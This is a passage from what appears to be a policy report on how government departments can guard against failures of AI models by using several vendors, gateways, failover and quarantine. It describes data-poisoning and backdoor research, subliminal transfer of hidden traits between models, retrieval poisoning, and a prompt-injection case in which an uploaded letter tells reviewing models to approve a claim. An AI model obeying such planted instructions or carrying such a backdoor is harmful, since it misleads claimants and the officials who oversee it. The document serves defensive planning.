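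China's control of its press provides better evidence that one source can influence several vendors' models. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports that an open training collection contained 3.1 million documents matching Chinese state-coordinated media, 1.64% of its Chinese-language text. After extra training on as few as 6,400 such documents, an open-weight Llama model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Commercial models showed the same tendency. Human raters compared the models' Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China's leaders and institutions, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3% of cases.

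This happened without anyone breaking into a system, and Beijing's newspapers were not necessarily written to influence language models. The result from commercial models is indirect, because it compares languages and can't isolate the effect of particular training documents. But it is what one would expect if the vendors' models had all learnt from the same controlled press, in which case buying from two vendors wouldn't correct the bias. A council whose assistant answers in several languages should test it in each.

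### Faults passed from one model to another

A model can inherit a fault without its developer handling the poisoned data, most directly through shared weights. Hu and colleagues found that training on clean data didn't reliably remove a backdoor, so if two companies adapt the same open-weight base model, both products may keep any backdoor it had.

Developers also train models on text written by other models, partly because it is cheap. Some planted material easily survives this process. Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite poisoned text, as developers do to improve their data. The rewriting removed nonsense strings but kept about two-thirds of the false claims.

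In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a stranger way for one model to inherit a trait from another, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. The experimenters told one model, the teacher, that it loved cats, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They threw out any reply that contained anything other than numbers and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often said cats, although a person checking that training data would have found no mention of them.

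In the original experiments, the preference passed from teacher to student only when both had the same base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, for example. This would help a buyer with two vendors, since a hidden trait in one company's model couldn't reach the other's through innocent-looking data.

Later work has complicated the finding but not overturned it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for three animals with Qwen and OLMo models and found no transfer in either direction. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials with small models and found some transfer between different models, but much less than between identical ones. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of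 students showed the preference more strongly than any student in the comparison group, typically by 35 percentage points. Between the Pythia and OLMo families, 14% did, typically by 2.5 points. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model was told to love cats and wrote a million lists of numbers. A Qwen student trained on these lists named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, and a Llama student did so in a few per cent. Each setting was run once.

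A shared base model therefore makes this kind of inheritance much stronger, but isn't necessary for it. The effect may also be rare outside the laboratory. Nief and colleagues found that it usually vanished when they changed the model's standing instructions, or when they adjusted all its weights instead of training a small add-on. Tang and colleagues did get the effect while adjusting all the weights, though in a very small model.

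Dubiński and colleagues gave a teacher model a backdoor that made it answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student model with the same base on the teacher's number lists. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that preferences can pass between model families when the training data is ordinary prose, even after filtering. Developers are far more likely to train on another model's prose than on its lists of numbers. A different base model therefore protects well against the original effect, but it is uncertain how well it protects against related ones.

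### The department's own data and its users' feedback

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a model to a narrower job. A benefits department might fine-tune a model on 20,000 past decision letters so that it writes in the house style. The department controls this data, or the contractor does if it prepares the file. A fault in the data affects every service that uses the fine-tuned model until the department replaces it with one trained on a clean file. This is much cheaper than repeating the pretraining, and the vendor's original model remains available in the meantime.

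A large fine-tuning dataset does not protect a model from poisoning. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights to obey harmful requests after a trigger, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They note that outside contractors often gather fine-tuning data and that an attacker could infiltrate them, but that researchers have studied how hard this would be in practice less than they have for poisoning web data.

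A second vendor doesn't help if the department trains both vendors' models on the same letters. Cohen and colleagues recommend dividing data between models to reduce shared mistakes. This would also help against poisoning if the department divided the letters by source, using one contractor's letters for one model and its own for the other, so that a poisoned source reached only one model. A random division would put some of the poisoned letters in each half. The department could also not fine-tune the second model at all and accept plainer letters from it.

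User feedback is the third way poisoned data can enter a model. Chatbots often invite users to mark an answer as good or bad, and a developer can use these ratings in preference optimisation. The vendor or the department decides whether to train on them. If a vendor uses ratings from all its customers to improve a general model, a campaign of false ratings by hostile users of one service could affect every customer. If the department uses the ratings only for its own adapted model, the harm stays within its services. In either case, the harm lasts until someone retrains the model without the false ratings.

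Souly and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers planted backdoors by corrupting preference data. Those researchers could alter the training data directly. A hostile user of a public service can only rate answers and hope the developer trains on the ratings, so the experiments don't show how practical such an attack would be. A second vendor should protect well against this kind of poisoning, provided the department doesn't give both vendors the same ratings.

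### Documents looked up at answer time

The benefits assistant searches the department's guidance before it answers. If someone has altered a passage, the assistant can give a false answer even though the model is sound and its weights are unchanged. This is called retrieval poisoning. The team that edits the guidance controls the data. The fault affects every service that searches the same database until somebody corrects the passage and clears any copies the search tool has stored, and letters that quoted the altered passage will still be wrong after that.

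Using a second vendor doesn't help when both models rely on the same database. If an intruder changes the savings limit in the shared guidance from £16,000 to £6,000, an assistant built on Claude and a checking tool built on GPT will probably both give £6,000, and the agreement will look like confirmation. A second source for the same fact, such as the text of the regulations, would expose the change if it were held in a system that the guidance editors can't alter.

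When a chatbot searches the open web, anyone who can publish a page has a chance to influence its answers. The most prominent example is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that mostly republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false stories from the network. According to The Decoder, the test used 15 stories, and the chatbots included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods 33% of the time and that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024. It concluded that the network was deliberately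 targeting the data that chatbots retrieve.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reached a much milder conclusion. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, repeatedly and from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was disputed or unverified. All the Pravda citations came from narrow questions about details that reputable news organisations hadn't covered. They attribute these citations to "data voids", subjects on which so little reliable material exists that a search returns whatever there is. They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing all of them, and counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

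The 33% and 5% figures come from different sets of questions, so they don't measure the same thing. Alyukov and colleagues' study was small, took place on one day, and included three questions about claims that the press had already widely debunked, which would lower the average. The explanations are also compatible, because the network's owners may well be writing for chatbots but succeeding only where nobody else has written on the topic. Neither study shows that the network changed any model's weights.

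In these tests, Copilot produced nearly all the Pravda citations, while Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers. A department that compared two chatbots would therefore have caught some of the errors. But several chatbots supported falsehoods in response to the same questions, as we would expect if they were drawing on the same few web pages. Many local government topics are data voids of this kind. A question about one council's hardship fund may have only one page that answers it, so limiting the assistant's search to official sites, and keeping those sites complete, would do more good than adding a second vendor.

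### Which diversity suits which attack

How a second model helps also depends on the kind of damage. If only one model has learnt a falsehood, comparing the two models' answers can reveal it. If one has a backdoor, the two may agree on every case until an input contains the trigger, so comparison gives little warning. A second model from another lineage still limits how many services the attacker can reach, and the department can move its work to that model once it suspects the first.

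| Where the corruption enters | What a second vendor's model adds | Diversity that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor's private training data | Strong protection, unless the vendors share a supplier | Vendor |
| Public web pages used in pretraining | Little, unless the vendors filter differently | Independently chosen training data |
| A base model that both vendors adapted | Almost none | Lineage |
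| Text written by a poisoned model | Good protection against traits hidden in number lists, less against those carried by prose | Lineage, including the models that wrote the training text |
| The department's fine-tuning file | None if both models learn from it | Separate data for each model |
| Users' feedback | Good protection if each model's ratings stay separate | Vendor, with separate feedback |
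| The department's guidance database | None | A second source for the same facts |
| Web pages found by search | Some, because chatbots choose sources differently | Official sources in place of the open web |

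## Designing services so that models can be replaced or compared

A department that has bought a second model still has to decide how to use it. It can run some services on one model and some on the other, hold one in reserve, or have both answer the same case. It can also keep a way of working that needs no model. Most departments would need a mixture, because each design handles some kinds of failure better than others.

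### Four designs

The simplest design is to run different services on different models. The department lists its services, notes which ones share claimants or clerks, and puts those on different models. If one model fails, a claimant who draws both housing and disability benefit loses only one of the two assistants. The government with four models in the earlier example used this design. It limits how far any failure spreads, but a service whose model has failed stays down, or keeps giving wrong answers, until someone repairs it.

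A service can keep a standby model ready to take over when its usual model fails. Software or staff then send requests to the standby, and move them back only after checking the repair. This works for outages, which are obvious, provided the standby runs on a different host. It also works for withdrawals, if the order that removed the first vendor doesn't cover the second. But a withdrawn model may never come back, in which case the standby becomes the usual model and the department needs a new standby. Design flaws and security compromises are harder to handle, because a faulty model keeps answering and nothing triggers the switch. In those cases, a standby helps only if somebody suspects the fault and the standby doesn't share it.

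A department can have several models answer the same case to catch a wrong answer before it reaches the claimant. For example, two models might each read a claimant's payslips and report her weekly earnings and whether her payment should change. They should work separately, because a model that sees the other's answer may follow it. A short program then compares the figures and decisions, not the wording of the letters. If they match, the department sends the letter; otherwise, a caseworker decides. As in the invented test of 1,000 closed cases, this check misses any mistake that both models make. Three models could settle disagreements by majority, but a split vote may well mean the claim is difficult, which is a reason for a person to look at it.

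Live comparison can also block a backdoor that earlier tests missed. When a claim contains the trigger, the corrupted model approves it, the clean one refuses it, and the case goes to a caseworker. But comparison makes outages more frequent. If each of two models is available 99.5% of the time and the rule needs both, the service is available only about 99% of the time. The rule must therefore cover cases where one model is unavailable. The remaining model could answer general questions, while decisions wait for staff.

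The last design falls back on fixed rules or trained people. A conventional program can work out how earnings affect a payment, but it can't interpret a muddled letter from an employer. Staff can interpret the letter, though far more slowly than a model. After the order against Anthropic, some Pentagon employees went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel, according to *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Military Times. A department needs people who still handle some cases without AI, a list of the cases they should take first, and a way into the records that doesn't go through the failed application. Even this design can share a fault with the model, because a clerk who reads an altered guidance page will give the same wrong savings limit as the assistant.

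| Design | Outage | Design flaw | Compromise | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models for different services | Fewer services stop | Fewer services give the wrong answer | Fewer services are affected by each attack | Fewer services stop, if the vendors differ |
| Active model and standby | Service resumes, unless both use the failed host or gateway | Helps once staff notice the flaw | Helps once staff suspect it, if the lineage differs | Service resumes, if the order doesn't cover the standby |
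| Several models on one case | Can make it worse | Catches mistakes that the models don't share | Can stop one corrupted model from acting | Continues, if the rule allows for a missing model |
| Fixed rules or staff | Essential work continues, more slowly | Avoids the model's mistakes | Works, unless the attacker also reached the records or guidance | Essential work continues, more slowly |

### How many models an attacker needs

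Adding models can make an attack easier or harder, depending on what one model can do alone. Suppose three models can each read a claim, and an attacker has an independent 2% chance a year of compromising each one. (These numbers are again invented.) The table shows the yearly chance that the attacker controls enough models to get a false claim paid or a valid one refused, assuming the uncompromised models always answer correctly.

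| Rule for paying a claim | Enough to pay a false claim | Enough to refuse a valid claim |
|---|---|---|
| One model decides, and the others are not used | One model: 2% | One model: 2% |
| Any of the three can approve it | One model: 5.9% | Three models: 0.0008% |
| All three must approve it | Three models: 0.0008% | One model: 5.9% |
| Two of the three must approve it | Two models: 0.12% | Two models: 0.12% |

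If any model can approve a payment, an attacker needs to corrupt only the weakest of the three. Sending each claim to whichever model is free creates nearly the same problem, since a fraudster can submit claims until one reaches the corrupted model. Requiring all three to agree prevents this, but it lets a single corrupted model block every valid payment. The two-out-of-three rule stops a single corrupted model from doing either. If a fifth of each model's risk comes from a shared cause, as in the earlier beta-factor example, the chance of either failure is at least 0.4% under all of these arrangements.

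A standby can also become the least secure model in a service. An attacker who has found a flaw in the standby might flood the active model with requests to force a switch. The standby therefore needs the same security tests as the model it replaces.

A voting rule protects payments only if the models can't bypass it. The program that counts the votes should hold the only key to the payment system, and the models should only be able to make recommendations. USAi's *API Documentation*, written for developers who use GSA's platform, similarly advises enforcing limits in code rather than relying only on written instructions to the model to prevent forbidden actions.

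Agreement between models doesn't help if one document misleads them all. In a prompt injection attack, a claimant could upload a letter containing hidden instructions for any model reading it to approve the claim. All three models might follow these instructions, even though nobody has compromised any of them.

### A request through a gateway

When a claimant asks about her new part-time job, the benefits application sends her question to the gateway with a fixed label, such as "benefits guidance, personal data, no decision". The gateway confirms that the request came from that application and removes her National Insurance number. A fixed label is safer than having another model classify each request, which would make every service depend on that model.

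Next, the gateway checks the list of models the service may use. A model should be on that list only if the department has approved it for this kind of data and it has passed the service's own tests. On USAi, the available models vary between customers, and an application can retrieve the current list from the platform. GSA may remove a model that doesn't meet its standards and says it will notify users.

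The gateway then picks a model from the list, usually the service's normal one, and sends the request to a specific version of it, because asking for "the latest" would let the vendor change the service without a test. If the vendors use different request formats, the gateway converts the request to the format the chosen model needs.

When the reply returns, the gateway might check that it is complete and that every sum of money in it also appears in the attached guidance. This would catch a savings limit that the model had made up, but not one that an intruder had changed in the guidance. If a reply fails the check, the gateway either requests another or passes the failed one to a member of staff.

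The gateway logs the time, the service, the exact model version, the version of the standing instructions, the guidance passages and the reply. Without this record, nobody could later find the claimants who received answers from a suspect model. The log should be stored where the gateway can't delete it, in case an intruder takes over the gateway. It will also hold personal data, so access needs to be limited. USAi's *Console* page for administrators offers some of these functions, including tracking sensitive data, managing permissions and recording usage.

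If the call fails, the gateway has to identify the cause before it tries another model. On USAi, error code 429 means the application has sent too many requests or used up its budget, and code 400 can mean a safety filter blocked the content. If a gateway treated both as outages, it would pass a blocked request to the next vendor, whose model might have no such filter. This could happen on USAi, which applies a Microsoft filter to OpenAI's and xAI's models but relies on the developers' own protections for Google's, Anthropic's and Meta's.

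### Failover step by step

The rule for choosing a model can be short. The thresholds in this pseudocode are invented, and "suspects" is officials' list of the models, base models, datasets and hosts they no longer trust.

```
choose_model(request):
    for each model approved for this service, best first:
        if it depends on anything in suspects,
           or nobody knows whether it does:             try the next
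        if over 5% of its calls failed in 2 minutes:    try the next
        if it failed its latest test questions:         try the next
        if it has reached its reserved capacity:        try the next
        return this model
    return the staff queue
```

On an ordinary day the suspects list is empty, so requests go to the usual model. The next two lines are health checks. The first uses the failure rate to detect an outage. The second uses test questions with known answers, run every few minutes, to detect a model that replies with nonsense. Neither check would detect a model that misstates one rule to one group of claimants, so someone has to suspect that model and add it to the list.

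Once officials list a base model as suspect, the first rule excludes every model adapted from it, including a standby from another company. Without that rule, the gateway might move a service from a poisoned model to a closely related one. But the rule depends on records of which base model each product was built from, and buyers often lack them. If the suspicion concerns web pages that any vendor might have used for training, nobody may know which models are unaffected, and all requests will go to staff. That might be right for payment decisions but excessive for a letter-drafting tool, so officials should set the rule separately for each service.

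An otherwise sound plan can fail if the standby model has too little capacity. If the active model handles 30 requests a second and the department has reserved room for 20 on the standby, the shortfall is 36,000 requests an hour, more than staff could handle. The gateway should therefore give urgent services the standby's capacity first and show everyone else an ordinary guidance page. The problem is worse in a withdrawal, because every department that has lost the same vendor may turn to the same replacement at once.

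The gateway shouldn't switch back to the original model as soon as one call to it succeeds, or requests could bounce between the two models. It can wait for, say, thirty minutes of normal service after an outage. A person should approve the switch back after a suspected compromise.

### A choice of models is not a tested standby

Governments have recently built platforms that offer several vendors' models, mainly so that staff can choose among them. GSA says USAi began as a six-month trial, and at launch it described the platform as a way to explore models before deciding what to buy. GSA's chief information officer, Dave Shive, told FedScoop that the agency had built a "model garden" because models have different strengths and weaknesses.

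USAi makes switching vendors easier. It offers 27 chat models from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI through one request format, so a developer can sometimes change vendor by changing the model's name in the request. But the documentation describes no automatic failover, so an application has to detect the failure and request another model itself. Each access key allows three chat requests a second, and an agency can set a weekly budget for each person that covers all their calls. An application that reaches either limit can't avoid it by switching models. OpenAI's and xAI's models also appear to run on Microsoft's Azure, since both have its filter, so an Azure outage might stop both.

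GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, opened in December 2025 with only Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), so staff can now use another chatbot if one stops working. But an official said in September that GenAI.mil had no API, an interface through which other software can call a model (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If so, a separate military application couldn't switch to the platform automatically.

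The Pentagon had depended on Claude alone on its classified networks. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, called this a mistake regardless of any dispute with Anthropic, because any one model might fall behind its rivals. In May the department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, partly to prevent "AI vendor lock". In a commentary for Federal News Network, Roslyn Layton explains that the Pentagon expects different things from these companies, such as computing hardware from Nvidia and large-scale deployment from Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon, so the agreements don't provide eight interchangeable models. She accepts that combining so many suppliers makes integration harder. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether all eight already had permission to operate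 on the classified networks.

By 10 September, more than six months after the order against Anthropic, Michael estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. The Pentagon had to plan and carry out this migration after losing its vendor's approval. It could take months because it was still allowed to use Claude in the meantime, which wouldn't have been possible in an outage or a suspected compromise.

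A choice of models also lets users compare answers. Lauren Kahn, a researcher and former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that users who do this learn that the systems don't all work the same way. Comparing answers this way is an informal version of having several models answer one case, but without a rule for what to do when they disagree.

The State Department came closer to real failover. Its internal chatbot, StateChat, already used several models, so staff could keep using it after the department removed Claude. However, StateChat moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, and according to an internal document described in TechRadar's *‘Anthropic’s Claude models are no longer available’*, its information then ended in May 2024. Staff who asked about later events could therefore get outdated answers.

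### What else has to move

How hard it is to replace a model depends largely on what people have built around it. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reported that about 100 US Treasury engineers had used Anthropic's products to write code and that, according to a spokesman, they had moved easily to alternatives. They presumably still had their code and needed only a new assistant to work on it. Maven, the Pentagon's intelligence and targeting software, was harder to move. Military Times reported that Maven contained many prompts and workflows made with Anthropic's coding tool, and that its supplier, Palantir, would have to rebuild parts of it. Other Pentagon developers expected to lose the agents they had made to search large amounts of data.

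Prompts are the easiest part to keep. A department can store its standing instructions as ordinary text, with a note of why it added each one. When it changes models, it can reuse the policy ("answer only from the guidance") and rewrite the wording it had tuned to the old model. It still has to test the result because, as USAi warns, models may respond differently to the same request.

Many services also let the model use tools, such as a program that looks up a claimant's next payment date. A tool definition describes what the tool does and what information the model should send it. The department should keep these definitions in a neutral format and convert them for each vendor. It should also check which features the new route supports. USAi doesn't support structured output, a setting that makes a model reply in a fixed format, so an application that relied on that setting elsewhere would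 need changes.

The models may not accept the same files. On USAi, Claude Sonnet can read a scanned PDF that contains only images, while Llama can't. If claimants send photographs of their payslips, a service that switches from Claude to Llama could fail for them but still work for people who type their questions.

The benefits assistant searches for guidance in a retrieval index, which often stores each passage as an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning. Embeddings from different models aren't comparable, so if the vendor withdraws the embedding model, the index can't be searched with new questions. The department can rebuild the index if it has kept the original passages. At USAi's limit of 100 embedding requests a second, with one passage per request, embedding a million passages would take just under three hours. A second index, built in advance with another vendor's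 model, would avoid the wait. Replacing only the model that writes the answers doesn't require a new index.

A department that fine-tunes a vendor's model on 20,000 decision letters usually can't transfer the adapted weights to a different model, but it can train the new model on the same letters if it has kept them.

Safety filters and test sets should belong to the department as well. A service that moves from GPT to Claude on USAi loses the Microsoft filter, and staff may not notice, so the service needs its own. The test set should include the closed cases with answers that caseworkers have agreed on, and some cases that neither vendor has seen. USAi advises developers to rerun their tests whenever they switch models, change prompts or add source documents.

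Security approval may take longer than any of this. Joe Saunders, the head of a company that sells security software to the government, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing military system could take 12 to 18 months. If Michael's account is right, Maven had moved in well under a year, so the estimate was too long for at least one important system. Even so, a standby model can't help in an outage if it still needs months of approval, so the department should get it approved while the first model is working.

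The Pentagon's wider purchasing reforms include a useful test of whether a system is replaceable. A document from the Aerospace Corporation (2026) proposes measuring success by whether qualified vendors can develop, test and integrate replacement parts from published interface descriptions, without the original developer's help. An AI department could try this by giving a second contractor its prompts, data and documentation and seeing whether the contractor can run the service on another model.

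### Keeping a standby usable

A standby model that carries no live traffic goes out of date. The team rewrites the active model's instructions after complaints and forgets to update the standby's. The vendor retires the version that the department tested, or an access key expires after the employee who set it up has left. Nobody notices these problems until the department tries to switch models.

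Frequent upgrades make this worse. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires vendors to be able to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). The requirement guards against models as dated as StateChat's replacement model, but each upgrade makes the previous comparison between the active model and the standby obsolete.

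In a shadow run, the gateway sends copies of some live requests to the standby and compares its answers with the active model's. Claimants see only the active model's answers, so the run can reveal broken formats and new disagreements without exposing them to the standby's errors. The standby's tools must be switched off or connected to dummy records, or it might make a second payment for the same claim. A shadow run also gives a second vendor real personal data. If the run copies only 2% of requests, it won't show whether the standby can carry the full load.

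Giving the standby model a small share of live work, perhaps 5%, tests more of the service, including how staff handle complaints about the model's answers. But 5% of claimants would then depend on a different model from everyone else, and if someone had poisoned that model, its answers would reach some of them every day. Splitting live work this way is easier to justify for general questions than for benefit decisions, which require equal treatment.

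Neither method replaces a timed exercise. At an agreed hour, staff block the active model and measure how long the gateway takes to detect the failure, how many requests fail and how accurate the standby's answers are. The first exercise can be on a quiet morning, but a later one should be at a busy time. To rehearse a vendor's withdrawal, staff should disable all of that vendor's keys, including those for embeddings and filters, because an assistant can keep working after losing its chat model but then fail when it searches the guidance. The exercise should also include an afternoon in which staff handle urgent cases without any model.

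An exercise by one department can't show what would happen if twenty departments switched to the same vendor at once. The departments would need to test the switch together, or get the vendor to guarantee capacity for all of them.

### When the gateway itself fails

A gateway protects services from the failure of one vendor, but it makes them all depend on the gateway. For outages, a rough calculation shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose each of two vendors is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages are independent and failover is instant, both will be down together for only about 13 minutes a year. If the gateway is down 0.1% of the time, the service loses about nine hours a year, nearly all because of the gateway, but this is still much less than 44. If the gateway were down 0.6% of the time, or about 53 hours a year, the department would do better to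 call one vendor directly.

A compromised gateway is more dangerous than one that is down, because it can read requests to every model and alter the replies. It can also expose every vendor's keys, as the malicious LiteLLM releases could have. A shared gateway also lets one organisation withdraw a model from many other organisations. GSA removed Anthropic from USAi on the day of Trump's order and reversed this after the March injunction. Both decisions affected agencies that used Claude through the platform.

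Departments can reduce the risk by each running their own copy of the gateway, with separate keys and machines. An outage or a stolen key at the tax department then needn't affect the benefits department. But if both install the same faulty update on the same night, both gateways will fail, so they should update on different days or use different software.

They can also pin the gateway's software to a version they have examined. But a pinned version keeps its security flaws, and someone has to decide quickly whether a repair is too urgent to wait for the usual checks, as with the PHP flaw.

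A direct emergency route lets an application call a vendor without the gateway. It needs a separate key, stored outside the gateway and tested in the switching exercises. The route skips the gateway's filters, its log and its block on suspected models, unless the application has its own versions of them. An attacker might disable the gateway to force requests onto this less protected route. Departments should therefore reserve the route for the few services that people can't do without for a morning, such as help with emergency payments, and let the others fall back on ordinary web pages and staff.

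## Quarantine after suspected data poisoning

Quarantine means restricting or stopping the use of a model suspected of data poisoning while investigators examine it. A gateway can move a service off the model in seconds, but people still have to decide whether the suspicion justifies the move, what to do with the model in the meantime and whether it can return to use.

This case and its numbers are invented. Six agencies, which deal with benefits, tax, housing, immigration, courts and veterans, share a model that labels 30,000 incoming letters, forms and reports a day as "urgent", "routine" or "no action". Staff read the urgent and routine documents. The model files the rest, about 6,000 a day, and closes their records, and nobody reads them. A central digital team made the model by fine-tuning an open-weight base model on past documents, some of them labelled by a contractor.

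### What official guidance covers

Official guidance helps with several steps of a quarantine but leaves the agency to make the central decisions about what counts as a sign of poisoning and how much evidence justifies taking a model away from its users. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, advises organisations to decide in advance who may shut a system down, agree with suppliers who will do what, protect evidence, and look for damage beyond the systems they know about. It covers cybersecurity incidents of every kind and lets each organisation set its own criteria for declaring one. NIST also publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which gives investigators common names for kinds of poisoning but isn't a response plan.

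*AI Data Security* (2025) covers poisoning in more detail. The NSA, the FBI and CISA (the American civilian cybersecurity agency) wrote it with counterparts in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Most of its advice concerns prevention. For example, if a training database fails its certificate check, developers should stop the training and audit the database. It lists incident-response planning among an operator's tasks but gives no procedure for quarantining a model already in service.

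The *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, includes a playbook for detecting poisoned training data. According to the coalition's *Defending AI Systems*, the framework also helps responders decide whether to return to an earlier model, clear poisoned memory or rebuild a search database.

### The first warning

On day 1, a Monday, the central team's monthly backdoor scan flags the triage model without an explanation. The model's accuracy on the usual test documents hasn't changed, and no agency has complained.

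Other warnings might have come first, such as a notice from a supplier or a run of complaints about lost letters. As a rule of thumb, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that a slow decline in performance suggests drift, while an abrupt change suggests an attack. Drift means that the incoming documents have gradually become different from those the model learnt from. The rule may work for crude poisoning but not for a backdoor, so the steady test results on day 1 do not rule one out.

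Most AI failures have innocent causes, though. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 AI incidents reported in the media between 1988 and 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. Those incidents came before today's language models, and successful poisoning may never reach the media, so the team can't use the figure to work out how often models are poisoned. It does support starting from a low estimate.

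### What a positive test is worth

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 comparable models is poisoned, and that the scanner flags 90% of poisoned models and 1% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, 100 would be poisoned, and the scanner would flag 90 of them. It would also flag 999 of the 99,900 clean models. The chance that a flagged model is poisoned is therefore

90 / (90 + 999) = 8.3%

About eleven alarms in twelve would be false. A government that scanned 500 models every month would get around five false alarms each time.

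Isolating a model means that it no longer affects any decision. This costs some amount C per day, whether or not the model is poisoned. If the model is poisoned, isolation also prevents some amount of harm, H, per day. After one positive test, isolation is worthwhile if

0.083 × H > C

The daily harm from a poisoned model must therefore exceed about twelve times the daily cost of isolation.

Without the model, staff would need three minutes to sort each document, or 1,500 hours a day, which costs £30,000 at £20 an hour. Officials guess that a poisoned model could misfile 300 documents a day and that each would do £800 of harm, or £240,000 in total. Isolating the model is therefore worth the cost only if the chance that it is poisoned is above one in eight, and the alarm alone doesn't establish that. With a tested standby, isolation costs only £4,000 a day in usage charges and extra checks,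 so a chance above one in 60 is enough to justify it.

Isolation becomes worthwhile when the estimated probability of poisoning reaches C divided by H. This threshold is 12.5% for an agency without a standby and 1.7% for an agency with one, so an agency with a standby can act on weaker evidence.

Partial measures can also justify their cost. Staff could read only the documents that the model marks for filing, which would take 300 hours and cost £6,000 a day. If this prevented 90% of the harm, the expected saving would be about £17,900 a day, so this check would be worthwhile even without a standby.

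The scanner's false-alarm rate matters a great deal, but testers know little about it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for open-weight models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that this scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The example's 90% detection rate is therefore realistic for the kinds of backdoor in that test. But with only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 21%. At a rate of 20%, a positive test in the example would mean only a 0.4% chance of poisoning. Testers would need to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

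A second test helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, a second positive raises the chance of poisoning from 8.3% to 89%, and a negative lowers it to 0.9%, which is low enough that every agency in the example could lift its restrictions.

However, two tests may share a weakness, just as two models may. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US intelligence research programme that began working on backdoor detection in 2020. The programme found that clean models often pick up accidental shortcuts that look like backdoors, such as treating a grassy background as a sign of a cow. Such a shortcut could set off both tests. The programme also found that combining detectors from several research teams worked better than combining detectors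 from one team.

### Tracing what depends on the model

The central team freezes the triage model at once, because this has almost no downside. It then has to find everything else that could have the same fault, including the standbys it is about to rely on.

Gateway logs show which applications have called the model. They include the six agencies and a seventh user that nobody had listed, a contractor whose product sorts parking appeals for a council that knows the product only by its brand name.

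Models derived from the triage model don't appear in call logs, so the team also searches training records. The benefits department trained the triage model further to read medical reports, and that version has probably inherited any backdoor. The courts service trained a small model on 200,000 of the triage model's past decisions. The small model has a different base model, but if poisoning made some of those decisions wrong, it will have learnt to repeat those errors.

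Last, the central team searches for other uses of the same training data. It had fine-tuned another vendor's model on the same labelled documents as a standby for the courts and immigration. If the fault is in those documents, both standbys may have it. The other four agencies' standby is a hosted model that follows written instructions and has not been fine-tuned, so it is the only one the team can use with some confidence.

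The NSA, CISA and FBI advise organisations to track which training data went into each line of models. With these records, a team can find the affected systems in a morning instead of phoning contractors for days. NIST warns that a superficial search can let an incident continue indefinitely on unmonitored systems.

### Five degrees of quarantine

An agency can quarantine a model without switching it off. The measures below run from mildest to most severe, and the agency can combine several.

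| Measure | What changes | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze updates | Nobody retrains the model, changes its instructions or trains it on users' ratings | After any credible alarm |
| Remove tool access | The model can read and answer, but can't close records, send letters or make payments | When the worst harm comes from actions that are hard to undo |
| Require human approval | A person decides before the model's answer takes effect | When enough staff are available and can check the answer against the original document |
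| Run without effect on decisions | The model receives copies of live work, while a standby or staff make the decisions | When a replacement is ready and investigators want to watch the model |
| Suspend | The model receives no work at all | When the model or its host might leak data, or live work has nothing more to show investigators |

A freeze should cover the model and its data but not urgent security repairs to the software around them. Human approval is weak protection if the approving official sees only the model's summary, since a poisoned model can leave out the important part. Officials who have approved hundreds of correct answers may also stop reading closely.

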